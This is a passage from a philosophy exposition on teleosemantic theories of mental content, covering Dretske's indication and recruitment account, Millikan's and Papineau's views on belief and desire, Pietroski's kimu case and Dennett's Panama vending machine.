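He looked for one among bacteria that live in the sea and contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. The magnets turn the cell like a compass needle, so that it swims along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards in the direction of magnetic north. A bacterium that swims that way leaves the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which is poisonous to it, and reaches sediment with very little oxygen. (Many bacteria of this sort can also sense oxygen, and some need a little of it, but Dretske's argument requires only the simple kind.)

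If a bar magnet held nearby reverses the field around the bacterium, the bacterium swims up and dies. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this appears to be an example.

Whether the magnets misrepresented anything depends on what they have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresented it. If it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field at that spot, they did so accurately, even though following them killed the bacterium.

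The history of selection doesn't obviously favour either description. The magnets led earlier bacteria to safety *by* aligning them with the local field, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Sober's distinction between warm coats and heavy ones doesn't settle the matter, because the weight of a coat did nothing for the bear, whereas following the field is how the bacteria reached the sediment. Dretske concluded that the bacteria are not a clear case of misrepresentation.

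We could perhaps accept that conclusion about bacteria. But when you see a chair across the room, your visual state correlates not only with the chair but also with a pattern of light at your eyes and a pattern of firing in your retinas. It must be about the chair, or you would not walk over and sit down. The problem of distal content is to explain why a state represents the distant (distal) thing instead of a nearer (proximal) event that carried information about it.

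### A learner with no fixed list of cues

Giving the bacteria more senses does not solve the problem, because it only lengthens the list of nearby cues that their steering state could have the function of indicating. If they could also find oxygen-free water by swimming away from light, the state would no longer correlate with any single nearby cue. But it would still correlate with the presence of one cue or the other, so it could have the function of indicating *local magnetic north or dim light*.

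In 1986 Dretske held that a creature's state determinately represents a distant thing, rather than the cues that signal it, only if the creature can go on learning new cues for that thing. Suppose an animal has a state that at first occurs only when it smells a fox. Over the summer it learns to go into the same state when it hears a certain rustle in the grass, and by autumn the alarm calls of jays have the same effect. The list of cues has grown, but each cue signals a fox. If the state has had one function all along, that function can't be to indicate the cues on any of these lists, because no list was right for the whole period.

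Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning ends at death, so there is a complete list of the cues an animal acquires after all. Dretske could reply that the relevant cues are those the animal *could* have acquired. Loewer was unsure whether this would work. One reason to doubt it is that the animal could also have learned to go into its fox state at the sight of a harmless dog. We could count the dog as a mistake and the jays as a new cue only if we already knew that the state was about foxes. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

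The requirement also has an awkward consequence for innate perception, since a visual system that needs no learning could never misrepresent anything.

Millikan's theory handles the bacteria without any learning. The machinery that drives the cell uses the magnets' pull. The cell's ancestors survived when they swam towards oxygen-free water, which required the pull to correspond to the direction of that water. This requirement is the same whatever causes the pull, so the bar magnet produces a false representation. Similarly, the state you are in when you look at the chair is about the chair rather than the pattern of light, because only the chair can hold you up. (Neander later offered a different solution, which bases content on the producer of the representation.) Millikan's answer seems the better of the two here, though it risks making contents too specific, such as *oxygen-free water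 with nothing in it that eats bacteria*.

### Reasons in a world of causes

By 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that can explain what a creature does, the subject of *Explaining Behavior*. He had previously required it for all content.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the problem that book addresses with a man called Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But he also walks there because nerve impulses made his muscles contract. If the impulses are enough to move him, it is hard to see what the content of his belief contributes. Similarly, a soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word she was singing meant. Dretske wanted to show that the content of a belief, unlike the meaning of the soprano's word,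 helps explain what happens.

Dretske began by treating a piece of behaviour as a process in which something inside the creature causes a movement. If someone pushes your arm, your arm moves, but you haven't done anything. He then distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets the process off, while a structuring cause explains why this internal state leads to this movement instead of some other.

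Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a friend's house, where the garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. You could know every detail of this process and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or someone did it as a joke. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect.

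An engineer designing a thermostat connects the metal strip to the furnace *because* the strip's curvature indicates the temperature. So what something indicates can be a structuring cause. But here it is one only through the engineer's beliefs, and beliefs are what Dretske was trying to explain. He needed a process that makes connections because of what things indicate, without anyone having to understand what they indicate, and he found it in learning from reward.

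### A rat, a lamp and a bar

In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) describes a cage with a bar in it and a switch outside. When the experimenter closes the switch, a lamp lights up in the cage and a second switch connects the bar to a food dispenser. A rat that presses the bar while the lamp is lit gets food.

Suppose there is also a buzzer that is unrelated to the food and never sounds while the lamp is on. The rat has a visual state that occurs when the lamp is on and an auditory state that occurs when the buzzer sounds. Before training, neither state has much influence on pressing.

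The numbers in this example are invented. At first, the rat has a 0.10 chance of pressing within a minute in either state. If a press brings food, the chance for the state the rat was in rises by a fifth of the gap between that chance and 1. If a press brings nothing, the chance for that state falls by a fifth of its current value.

| Presses made in that state | Chance of pressing when the lamp is lit | Chance of pressing when the buzzer sounds |
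|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The next day the lamp comes on and the rat presses the bar. The light triggers the visual state, which makes the paw move. A physiologist could in principle describe every step from the retina to the muscle without mentioning what any state represents. But the visual state, unlike the auditory state, leads to pressing because it occurred when the lamp was lit, and pressing brought food at those times. If the experimenter had connected the food to the buzzer, the same learning process would have strengthened the link between the auditory state and pressing instead. So the visual state now moves the paw partly because it indicated that the lamp was lit.

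Dretske calls this recruitment. Learning gives an internal state a role in causing movement because of what the state indicates, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating it. On Dretske's account, the state then represents that the lamp is lit, and it counts as a belief or at least a primitive forerunner of one. He borrowed from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer.

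Now suppose sunlight glances off the experimenter's watch into the rat's eyes. The visual state occurs and the rat presses, but no food comes. The state's function was to indicate that the lamp was lit, and the lamp was not lit, so the rat has made a mistake.

Critics have objected that the state's content comes too late to explain anything. The visual state did not represent the lamp until learning had linked it to pressing, so its representing the lamp cannot be why the link formed. This is true, but it may matter less than it seems. The link formed because the state indicated the lamp, and to say that the state represents the lamp is to say that the link formed for this reason, just as to call a mark on the skin a burn is to say what caused it.

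Lockery and Stich checked Dretske's account against the neuroscience of the 1980s. Researchers had long known of cells whose activity correlates with particular features of what an animal sees or touches, and of places in the brain and spinal cord where artificial stimulation produces a twitch, a scratch or a blink. Little was known about how learning from reward connects the two, so Lockery and Stich looked instead at Pavlovian conditioning, in which the reinforcer follows a signal such as a bell whatever the animal does. They found that Dretske's sketch agreed well with the mechanisms then known, but concluded that it misses features that mental representation must have in humans. One obvious gap is that people act on beliefs they have only just formed. If you read a notice about wet paint, you keep your hands off the door, although no reward has ever followed that particular thought.

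### Retraining, and jobs that evolution assigns

Later learning can also change what a cell responds to. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, describes experiments in which monkeys learned to press different buttons for pictures of cats and dogs, and some cells in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. The researchers then made the correct button depend on a feature that some cats and some dogs shared, such as long legs. Some of the cat cells then came to respond to long-legged animals.

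Usher argues that a theory based on history should count these cells as still representing cats, because most of their history involves cats. He thinks it makes more sense to judge what they represent by what they respond to now. If defenders of the historical theory reply that only the latest training counts, he says, they concede that present performance fixes the content.

Dretske's account doesn't seem open to this objection. What matters is the history that explains why a cell now contributes to pressing a certain button, and its length and date are irrelevant. After retraining, the cell contributes because of its connection with long legs. Halfway through the retraining, however, its content may well be unsettled.

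Evolution connects internal states to movements too. Some moths swerve when they hear a bat, without having learned to. Dretske denied that an individual moth swerves because of what its internal state indicates. He argued that it swerves because its genes built it that way, and that its nervous system would have developed the same way even if there had been no bats in its lifetime.

The argument depends on a view of natural selection that Sober defended by comparing it to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can read, since he would have been able to read wherever he was. Likewise, selection explains why there are so many swerving moths, but not why this one swerves. This view seems too strict for moths, because this moth owes its existence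 and its genes to ancestors that escaped from bats, whereas Sam existed and could read before anyone tested him.

In *Naturalizing the Mind* Dretske gave evolution a larger role. He held that a system represents a property when it has the function of indicating that property's value, which it does by going into different states for different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a part of the visual system that goes into different states for lines at different angles. On his account, evolution gives the senses such functions, which fix the content of experiences, while learning gives particular states further functions, which fix the content of beliefs.

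The change lets the account cover innate perception and states that have never occurred before, much as Millikan's mapping rules do. It also brings back the problem of distal content, because Dretske's 1986 answer relied on learning new cues, and a sense whose workings are fixed from birth has a fixed set of cues.

### What hunger is for

Seeing the lamp is not enough to make a rat press. A rat that has just eaten its fill still sees the lamp, but food will not reinforce anything it does. Under the table's rule, ten presses followed by unwanted food would leave its chance of pressing at 0.01, as with the buzzer.

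Dretske built his theory of desire on this difference. A desire for an outcome is an internal state that makes that outcome reinforcing. While a creature is in that state, getting the outcome makes the creature more likely to repeat, in similar circumstances, the movements that led to it. Hunger is a desire for food because food reinforces what a hungry animal does. The outcome that has this effect is the desire's satisfaction condition. Hunger doesn't need to indicate food, and it usually occurs when there is none around.

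So the trained rat's behaviour has two structuring causes. The visual state helps move the paw because of what it indicated, and hunger helps because of what pressing led to. "It pressed because it saw the lamp and wanted food" mentions both. The account also solves an old puzzle about how behaviour can be aimed at a goal that hasn't been reached. Earlier pellets are why a hungry rat presses when the lamp is lit, so the food it is after now doesn't have to cause the pressing. That food hasn't arrived yet, and never will if the dispenser is empty.

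In Dretske's account, the object of a desire depends less on history than the content of a belief does. A young animal that has never tasted sugar could be in a state that would make sugar reinforcing, and by Dretske's definition it would seem to want sugar already. Learning then explains why this desire leads to one movement and not another. The definition does not exclude machines trained by reward.

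The definition is harder to apply to more elaborate desires. Money doesn't reinforce as food does, at least at first, and people want it because they believe it will get them other things. Dretske therefore distinguished "pure" desires, which the definition covers directly, from desires derived from them through beliefs. But a woman may want her grandchildren to do well after her death, and that outcome can't reinforce anything she does while alive. If her wish derives from a pure desire, perhaps that desire is for the comfort of thinking about their future, which isn't what she would say she wants. *Dretske and Socrates* (1990), a dissertation on the two philosophers' theories of motivation, develops Dretske's view into the thesis that all desire is for homeostasis, the body's internal balance. This thesis fits hunger and thirst much better than it fits the woman's wish for her grandchildren.

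Hungry rats will learn to do things for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no food value. Because the sweet taste reinforces what they do, Dretske's definition seems to imply that hunger is partly for sweetness, even though hunger presumably helped ancestral rats survive by getting them nourishment.

### When the training is not perfect

Dretske's definition of indication creates a problem for his account of recruitment. A thing can be selected for doing something only if some items of its type have done it. Hearts could be selected for pumping even if many pumped badly, because some of them pumped. But indication requires a probability of one, so within a given region and period, either all the states of a type indicate the lamp or none do. Suppose that sunlight had produced one in ten of the rat's visual states during training. The probability that the lamp was lit, given the state,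 would then have been 0.9, so the state would not have indicated the lamp, and learning could not have recruited it for doing so.

Fodor had already attacked a related idea in Dretske's 1981 book. Dretske had proposed that a concept gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off, and that error becomes possible afterwards. Fodor replied that there is no principled way to say when the period ends. He also asked what *would* have happened if the wrong thing had turned up during it. On his argument, even if no sunlight entered the rat's cage during training, sunlight would have produced the visual state if it had. So the state was reliably connected from the start with *the lamp or a flash of sunlight*, which means the rat is right when sunlight later sets it off. In 1990 Fodor also questioned whether states that are often wrong later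 could have been perfect, or close enough to it, during recruitment.

Dretske can appeal to the channel conditions. Perhaps stray sunlight violates them, and the state does indicate the lamp under the proper conditions. But then he has to say which conditions are proper, and his answer risks being circular, as the causal theory's account of good conditions did.

Dretske could also accept indication that falls short of certainty. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, and DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, reports Millikan's complaint that many of Dretske's examples are only statistical. Dretske had argued against this in 1981. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that it is raining and the information that it is cold without carrying the information that it is both, since the probability of both might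 be only 0.81. Information would also be lost along a chain of messages, each 90 per cent reliable.

These are good arguments about knowledge, but recruitment doesn't seem to need such a high standard. Animals learn well from signals that are right nine times out of ten. The main problem with relaxing the requirement is explaining what the rat's visual state represents. With one false alarm in ten, the state occurs with the lamp 90 per cent of the time and with *the lamp or a flash of sunlight* all of the time. If the state represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, it would represent the lamp or a flash of sunlight, and the rat could not be wrong. Something other than the strength of the correlation has to favour the lamp. The obvious candidate is that the sunlight never brought any food.

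Stich describes a case in which it is unclear what a state indicates. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies do not store the monarch's poison, but they look like monarchs, so birds avoid them too. The state that makes a bird avoid a butterfly indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but *monarch or viceroy* where viceroys are common. Stich imagines a region in which viceroys gradually become rarer from one end to the other, and asks at what point the state starts to indicate only monarchs. There seems to be no answer, so there also seems to be no answer to whether a bird in the middle makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy. A vague boundary would be tolerable, but the stranger result is that what a bird represents depends on how many viceroys live in places it has never visited.

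In *Indication and Adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that the way it fails points towards a better theory.

### Could anything have the function of securing a correlation?

In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), Millikan went further and argued that no system can have the function of producing states that carry correlational information, even if the correlation can be imperfect. A correlation holds across many cases. Your visual system can put you in a certain state when you look at something red, but it doesn't affect whether other people's visual systems do the same. So it can't have the function of securing a general correlation across human beings between that state and red things.

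Considering one creature at a time removes the dependence on other perceivers, but not on the rest of the world. Dretske's rat learned by itself, so its visual state only has to correlate with the lamp in that rat. But whether a bird's state correlates with monarchs depends partly on its eyes and partly on whether there are viceroys nearby, and nothing in the bird can keep viceroys away. So the system that is supposed to have the function of securing a correlation is at most partly responsible for it.

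The objection seems sound against the idea that a system has the function of *making* its states reliable. It has less force against recruitment as Dretske describes it, because the rat needed only that the correlation existed, whatever caused it. But Millikan's point that a function must be one of a thing's effects still applies, since correlating with the lamp is not an effect of the rat's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske's central idea could survive if carrying information depended on causes instead of correlations. The function would then belong to the mechanism that produces the state.

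Millikan also objects that regularities connect kinds of things, so a state that represents by indication could not be about a particular individual. DeLancey gives the example of George Bush, about whom there can be information but no laws. Chediak accepts Millikan's other criticism, about natural information, but thinks this one is only partly right.

### The lamp or the food

Stich's main question about his cage is which of many conditions the rat's visual state has the function of indicating. While the state occurs, the lamp is lit, the laboratory has electricity, both switches are closed and pressing the bar will produce food. The state indicates all of these conditions. Stich thinks we can dismiss the electricity supply, but he sees no way to choose among the others. He wonders why we shouldn't say that the state's function is to indicate that pressing will bring food.

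He also gives a more natural case. When Clyde is drunk, he fumbles with the lock and beats his dog, Fido. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state indicates a certain noise, Clyde's fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's bad mood, and a beating for any dog that stays upstairs.

Recruitment seems to favour one end of each list. The second switch, not the lamp, made pressing worthwhile, because it connected the bar to the dispenser. If someone had lit the lamp but left that switch open, pressing would have achieved nothing and the rat would not have learned to do it. So if the state represents whatever explains why its job was worth having, it represents that pressing will bring food, and Fido's state represents a coming beating. But this is Millikan's answer, reached by asking what the user needed. To keep the lamp and the noise as what the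 states represent, Dretske has to give weight to what each state responds to, as well as to why responding that way was useful.

The two philosophers agree that history fixes content without an interpreter, and Dretske even accepted that a car formed by accident would have no gauge that could be wrong. They disagree about three things:

- **What can be a content.** For Dretske, a state can represent only a condition that it indicated while it was acquiring its function. For Millikan, the state need not have been reliable, so a beaver's splash can represent danger even if 99 per cent of splashes are false alarms. It could not have that content on Dretske's account.
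- **Which history counts.** Millikan treats evolution and learning alike. Dretske came to accept that evolution can give a state content, but he held that a state's content explains what a creature does only if learning in that creature's own lifetime linked the state to the movement.
- **What a desire is for.** Dretske's answer is whatever outcome the desire makes reinforcing. Millikan's is the outcome that the desire has the function of bringing about. For a hungry rat with a supply of saccharin, these are different things.

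## What a desire aims at, from Papineau's theory to the kimu

David Papineau, a British philosopher, agreed with Millikan that a desire is for the outcome it has the function of bringing about. He based his 1984 theory of human belief and desire on this idea, so that what a belief represents depends on what desires are for. Many philosophers of the 1970s described beliefs and desires as inner states that are caused by perception and in turn cause behaviour. Papineau thought this description left out what the states are about.

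Adding that a desire is for whatever it leads to doesn't help, because then no desire could go unsatisfied. A desire for ice-cream sometimes leads to ice-cream and sometimes to a pointless walk to a closed shop, so its object would be *ice-cream or a pointless walk*. This is the disjunction problem again, with effects in place of causes.

### Desires first, then beliefs

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau (1993) argues that a desire's "real satisfaction condition" is the effect the desire has the biological purpose of producing. He uses "purpose" to mean etiological function, a function that comes from past selection. That selection can be natural selection or learning within one person's lifetime.

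Beliefs need different treatment, because no belief has an effect of its own. The belief that there is food in the fridge sends a hungry person to the kitchen and a dieter out for a walk. What beliefs do in general is help to satisfy whichever desires are active at the time. So a belief's truth condition is whatever must hold for actions based on it to satisfy the desires it works with. Papineau's example of the fridge goes like this:

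1. You are in a state that exists because states of its type got people fed. Its satisfaction condition is that you have food.
2. This state combines with another one, and together they send you to the fridge.
3. Going to the fridge will get you food only if there is food in it.
4. The other state is therefore the belief that there is food in the fridge.

As in Millikan's theory, a belief's content doesn't depend on what caused it. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau imagines a forgetful person whose beliefs about the fridge come from what used to be in it. If he goes to the fridge when he wants ice-cream, he believes that there is ice-cream in it now. Getting what you want by luck doesn't make a belief true. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) describes a thirsty monkey that sets off towards a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief was false,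 because the belief's job was to fit the monkey's movements to water in the stream.

Several philosophers, starting with Ramsey in 1927, have connected truth with successful action without mentioning selection. On this view, actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires. Papineau accepts the connection but compares it to a single equation with two unknowns, what someone believes and what she desires. Suppose a woman opens a fridge. She may want food and believe there is some inside, or she may want cold air on her face and believe that opening the door will provide it. Either way, she gets what she wants if her belief is true. Watching what she does next would rule out one of these pairs, but we can always reinterpret her beliefs if we reinterpret her desires to match. Papineau uses selection to fix the desires. If the state that moved her exists because it got people fed, she wants food.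 Most actions depend on several beliefs, so he then treats the truth conditions of all her beliefs as the joint solution to a set of equations.

Some theories explain what a desire is for without appealing to selection history. Russell suggested in 1921 that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people stop wanting things they find they can't have. Dretske held that a desire is for whatever it makes reinforcing. Papineau objects that buying chocolate at the corner shop has never made him want to visit the shop for its own sake.

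### When selection favours a false belief

The philosopher Ned Block put a difficult case to Papineau. Perhaps people facing an unavoidable fight tend to believe that they won't be hurt, because ancestors who believed this did not flinch. The belief would then serve its purpose even when they are about to be hurt, and Papineau's theory would seem to count it as true.

Papineau replies that such a belief has the special function of preventing flinching as well as the normal function of any belief, which is to help satisfy the desires it works with. Only the normal function determines its content. In his example, Cuthbert Coward would much rather stay unscratched than win. If Cuthbert fights because he is convinced that he is safe, and comes home wounded, the belief has performed its special function but failed at its normal one, so it was false.

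This seems a fair reply, since the belief got Cuthbert to fight only through its normal function. But it also means that selection can work against what a person wants. Cuthbert's desire to avoid injury would have kept him out of the battle and deprived him of a share of the spoils, so selection gave him a belief that frustrates the desire.

### Sex without babies

People often want sex without wanting babies. Yet the desire for sex presumably spread because it led to sexual activity, which led to conception and then to healthy offspring. Selection favoured the desire because of each of these effects, so any of them could be its satisfaction condition. If that condition is healthy offspring, a couple who successfully use contraception have failed to get what they wanted.

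Papineau begins by asking why we have such desires at all. He imagines creatures so intelligent that they could have evolved with the single aim of passing on their genes and worked out for themselves how to do it. Our ancestors could not have worked this out, so selection favoured more immediate goals, such as warmth, food and sex, which went together with reproductive success reasonably well. We still have those goals, so people go on eating chocolate even when they know that it makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive success, which the imagined creatures would never do.

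This explains why short-term desires were useful, but the theory still needs a way to say that the desire's object is sex and not conception. In 1993 Papineau proposed that a desire's own purpose is the result it leads us to pursue whether or not we believe this result will lead to anything further. For example, people who know they are infertile still pursue sex. The proposal also seems to exclude earlier steps, such as going to a party, since someone who goes in the hope of sex will stay at home on learning that there is no chance of it.

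Papineau later adopted an idea of Neander's about malfunction. If oxygen doesn't reach your muscles, the fault may lie in your heart rather than your lungs, but if oxygen doesn't get into your blood, something is wrong with your lungs. Oxygenating the blood is therefore the function specific to the lungs, even though they also have the function of supplying the muscles. Papineau applies this to desires. When sex doesn't lead to conception, the reproductive organs may be at fault. Only a lack of sexual activity, he says, implies that the sexual desire itself is malfunctioning.

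That last claim is hard to accept. A healthy desire for sex may go unsatisfied because nobody else is willing or because the person has gone to the wrong address. On Papineau's own theory, desires work only together with beliefs, so a false belief can prevent a healthy desire from being satisfied. If we counted only the effects for which the desire alone is responsible, we might be left with little more than a readiness to act in certain ways. Papineau could reply that the relevant effect is the most immediate one at the level of analysis where the desire appears as a single component, but then we need a reason to choose that level.

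The 1993 proposal looks stronger to me than its successor. We can restate it as the historical claim that the desire spread by driving our ancestors towards sex, whatever they believed about children. Its weakness is that it mentions beliefs, whose contents were supposed to depend on the contents of desires. Perhaps we can determine both sets of contents together, but then we are no longer determining those of desires first.

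The beliefs that serve the desire raise the same question. The belief that someone is a possible sexual partner would represent a possible co-parent if we treated it as part of a larger system for producing children. Papineau admits this, and answers that to get determinate contents we must insist that only the system of beliefs and desires counts, which sounds more like a stipulation than a finding.

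### The kimu

In 1992 Paul Pietroski published a story meant to show that theories of this kind attribute the wrong thoughts and desires to creatures. The kimu are simple, colour-blind animals. Their only enemies are the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red things. Kimu that inherit the mechanism enjoy the sensation and seek it out. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them out of the valley while the snorf hunt. They leave more descendants for this reason alone, and the mutation spreads.

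Pietroski would say that B represents red and that the kimu climb the hill because they like seeing it. But seeing red did not itself benefit the kimu, and B helped their ancestors only when it led them away from snorf. On a theory that ties content to past benefits, B therefore represents something like *no snorf this way*, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this unbelievable, because a kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one if it did.

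He also proposes a test in which a red flag is planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf. The kimu will eagerly join the snorf, as we would expect of animals that want to see red. The test isn't decisive, because a defender of Millikan can say that the flag produced a false B, just as a dance can send bees to a mown meadow. But an animal trying to avoid snorf ought to respond to some sign of snorf other than a lack of red, and the kimu respond to none.

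Millikan accepted in 2000 that on her theory B represents fewer snorf in that direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her reply that we must distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it. Otherwise, she argued, a tortoise couldn't think that there is food in a certain direction. Nobody can see that something is nutritious, so nutritiousness can't cause the tortoise's visual state. The example shows that a theory of content must allow thoughts to represent properties the senses don't respond to, but it doesn't establish that the kimu's thoughts do.

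Price (2001), who bases her own theory of content on a detailed account of functions, defended Millikan's verdict in another way. She holds that we ascribe contents to make sense of what creatures do, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. But people do climb hills to watch the sunrise. Her reading also makes it puzzling that the kimu walk up to the flag, unless we add that they cannot represent snorf correctly when something red is nearby. And choosing contents because they make the best sense of behaviour applies the standard that Davidson and Dennett proposed, so a teleosemanticist who needs it to defend a result has given up some of the theory's independence from interpretation.

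Neander's theory implies instead that B represents red. The mechanism did respond to red, but it never tended to respond to the absence of snorf, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Her theory is about perception, however, and doesn't cover what the kimu want.

Papineau thinks that Pietroski's story leaves out an important fact, namely whether B ever does anything except get kimu away from snorf. If it doesn't, he sees nothing very odd in saying that B represents safety from snorf. We resist saying this because we imagine the kimu with eyes like ours, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If B did guide many activities with different goals, it would have to correspond to something relevant to all of them, and that could well be redness.

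This is a good answer about B, but it fits awkwardly with Papineau's view that a desire is for the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, which is why people want sex and not conception. The most immediate effect of the kimu's urge seems to be getting to something red. Whether this keeps a kimu safe depends on how badly snorf climb hills. By the reasoning about sex, the kimu want red things, and safety is a further benefit, as children are for us. Papineau might reply that the cases differ, because no other organ is to blame when a snorf eats a kimu that has reached the flag. But sex can also fail to produce a child because the *other* person is infertile, and he would hardly say that this defeats the desire for sex.

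### Desires with no useful past

The kimu's urge at least had a history of success, but some desires have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots as horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted to do this, so if someone now did, there would be no earlier desires of the same type whose effects selection could have favoured. A theory that gives content directly to whole desires would imply that this one has no content the first time it occurs.

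Other desires are common but can't bring about what is desired, such as the desires for rain tomorrow and for immortality. Still others do lead to their own satisfaction, but selection would not favour them for doing so. The encyclopedia's examples are the desires to smoke and to kill one's children. Smoking is perhaps the weaker example, since learning from reward could preserve a smoker's desire for cigarettes even while they ruin the smoker's health. Nothing similar seems likely for killing one's children.

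Millikan's derived functions can account for the magnolia dance, just as they did for the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Papineau applies the same idea to thoughts, using the example "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anyone had thought before he wrote it down. But this doesn't explain what gives such a thought its particular content. He answers that the mind builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts, each of which can have a history even if the combination has none.

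The desire for rain tomorrow shows how this works. The concept RAIN has contributed to many useful beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining, which leads people to take shelter. TOMORROW has helped them save food for the next day. If each concept has acquired its content by contributing to thoughts like these, someone can combine the two to form a desire for rain tomorrow. Its satisfaction condition is that it rains tomorrow, even though no such desire has ever produced rain. In the same way, a desire to find a unicorn might draw its content from HORSE and HORN, even though unicorns have never existed.

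According to the encyclopedia, Papineau has to show that this concession isn't ad hoc. He needs to explain why the desire to blow up a plane with explosives in a shoe should get its content from its parts if the belief that there is food in the fridge gets its content as a whole. He has an independent reason for appealing to parts, which comes from beliefs that are always true. Snow is always white and grass is always green, so it is correct, though useless, to say that the belief that snow is white will serve its purpose if and only if grass is green. To rule out grass being green as the content of that belief, we have to look at what SNOW contributes to all the beliefs it occurs in. This makes the appeal to parts less arbitrary, but it also applies to the belief about the fridge. FOOD and FRIDGE must have contents of their own, which they get from their roles in many beliefs and desires.

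A larger problem with the appeal to parts is that it limits the reach of Papineau's definition. Once people can build desires out of concepts, a desire may be satisfied by something that selection never favoured any desire for producing. The definition then applies directly only to the desires from which concepts first acquired their contents. Selection history still helps to determine what people are able to want, but it no longer determines which of those things they do want. The appeal to parts also leaves the problem about sex and babies unsolved. Because SEX and BABY are different concepts, we can say that someone wants one without the other, but we then have to explain why SEX is about sexual activity and not about the conception that sometimes follows it.

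### What a person can be said to want

Papineau imagines a woman whose recurring desire takes her to a certain spot in a park. She isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere, and everyday psychology may have no way to decide. On his theory there is still a fact about what she wants, because some earlier effect of the desire is the reason she still has it. If that effect was seeing the flowers, she wants to see the flowers, even if she tells her friends that she goes for the quiet. The theory therefore allows people to be wrong about their own goals, but it doesn't support the claim that what they really want is to pass on their genes.

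Papineau argues that the theory must usually agree with everyday judgements, though he expects it to overrule them occasionally. People who want ice-cream, and whose beliefs are true, generally get ice-cream. Presumably their brains differ in detail. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if these different brain states led to the same result, unless evolution or learning had preserved them because they led to it. This is a good reason to think that selection of some kind lies behind our desires, but a weaker reason to think that selection will settle exactly what they are for. A process that preserved states because they led to ice-cream would also have preserved states that led to something cold and creamy.

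The woman in the park may present the same difficulty. If the flowers and the quiet have always come together, and both have helped to keep her coming back, her history may not determine whether she wants both or would be satisfied with either. If she goes because of a plan she has just made, we may learn nothing about her aim from the history of her visits, and we have to ask what concepts the plan contains. And if she also wants to finish her work but can't do both this afternoon, Papineau's theory specifies what would satisfy each desire, but not which matters more to her.

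## Whether selection history settles content without an interpreter, 1987 to the present

If a woman's history leaves open whether she visits the park for the flowers or for the quiet, perhaps the answer depends on how we choose to interpret her. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that any creature's mental states can be open in this way. He agreed with Millikan that what a state means depends on what selection designed it for, and he counted her as an ally. But he thought working out what selection designed something for is a kind of interpretation, and that when two good interpretations disagree, there is nothing further to discover.

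### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's main example is a soft-drink machine built in the United States, with a device that tests coins. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put the device into Q. The laws of physics connect slugs with Q just as firmly as they connect quarters with Q, so these cases are mistakes only because the machine's designers and owners want it to detect quarters.

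Now someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine accepts them too. In Panama, a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug. Dennett says that what Q means when the first quarter-balboa goes in depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q means *quarter-balboa* from the first coin. If it arrived by mistake, the first Q means nothing, and later ones come to mean *quarter-balboa* once somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

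Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, whose states have only derived intentionality. Dennett argued that we are in the same position. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to carry your sleeping body safely for four hundred years. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans you could not foresee. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans get whatever meaning they have from your purpose in building it. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" that exist to preserve their genes. On that description we resemble the robot, and Dennett concluded that our intentionality derives from natural selection as the robot's derives from you.

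Natural selection has no intentions and keeps no notes. So if biologists can defend two accounts of what an organ is for, they can't consult the designer to choose between them. (Dennett doubted that this would settle the matter anyway, since someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight.)

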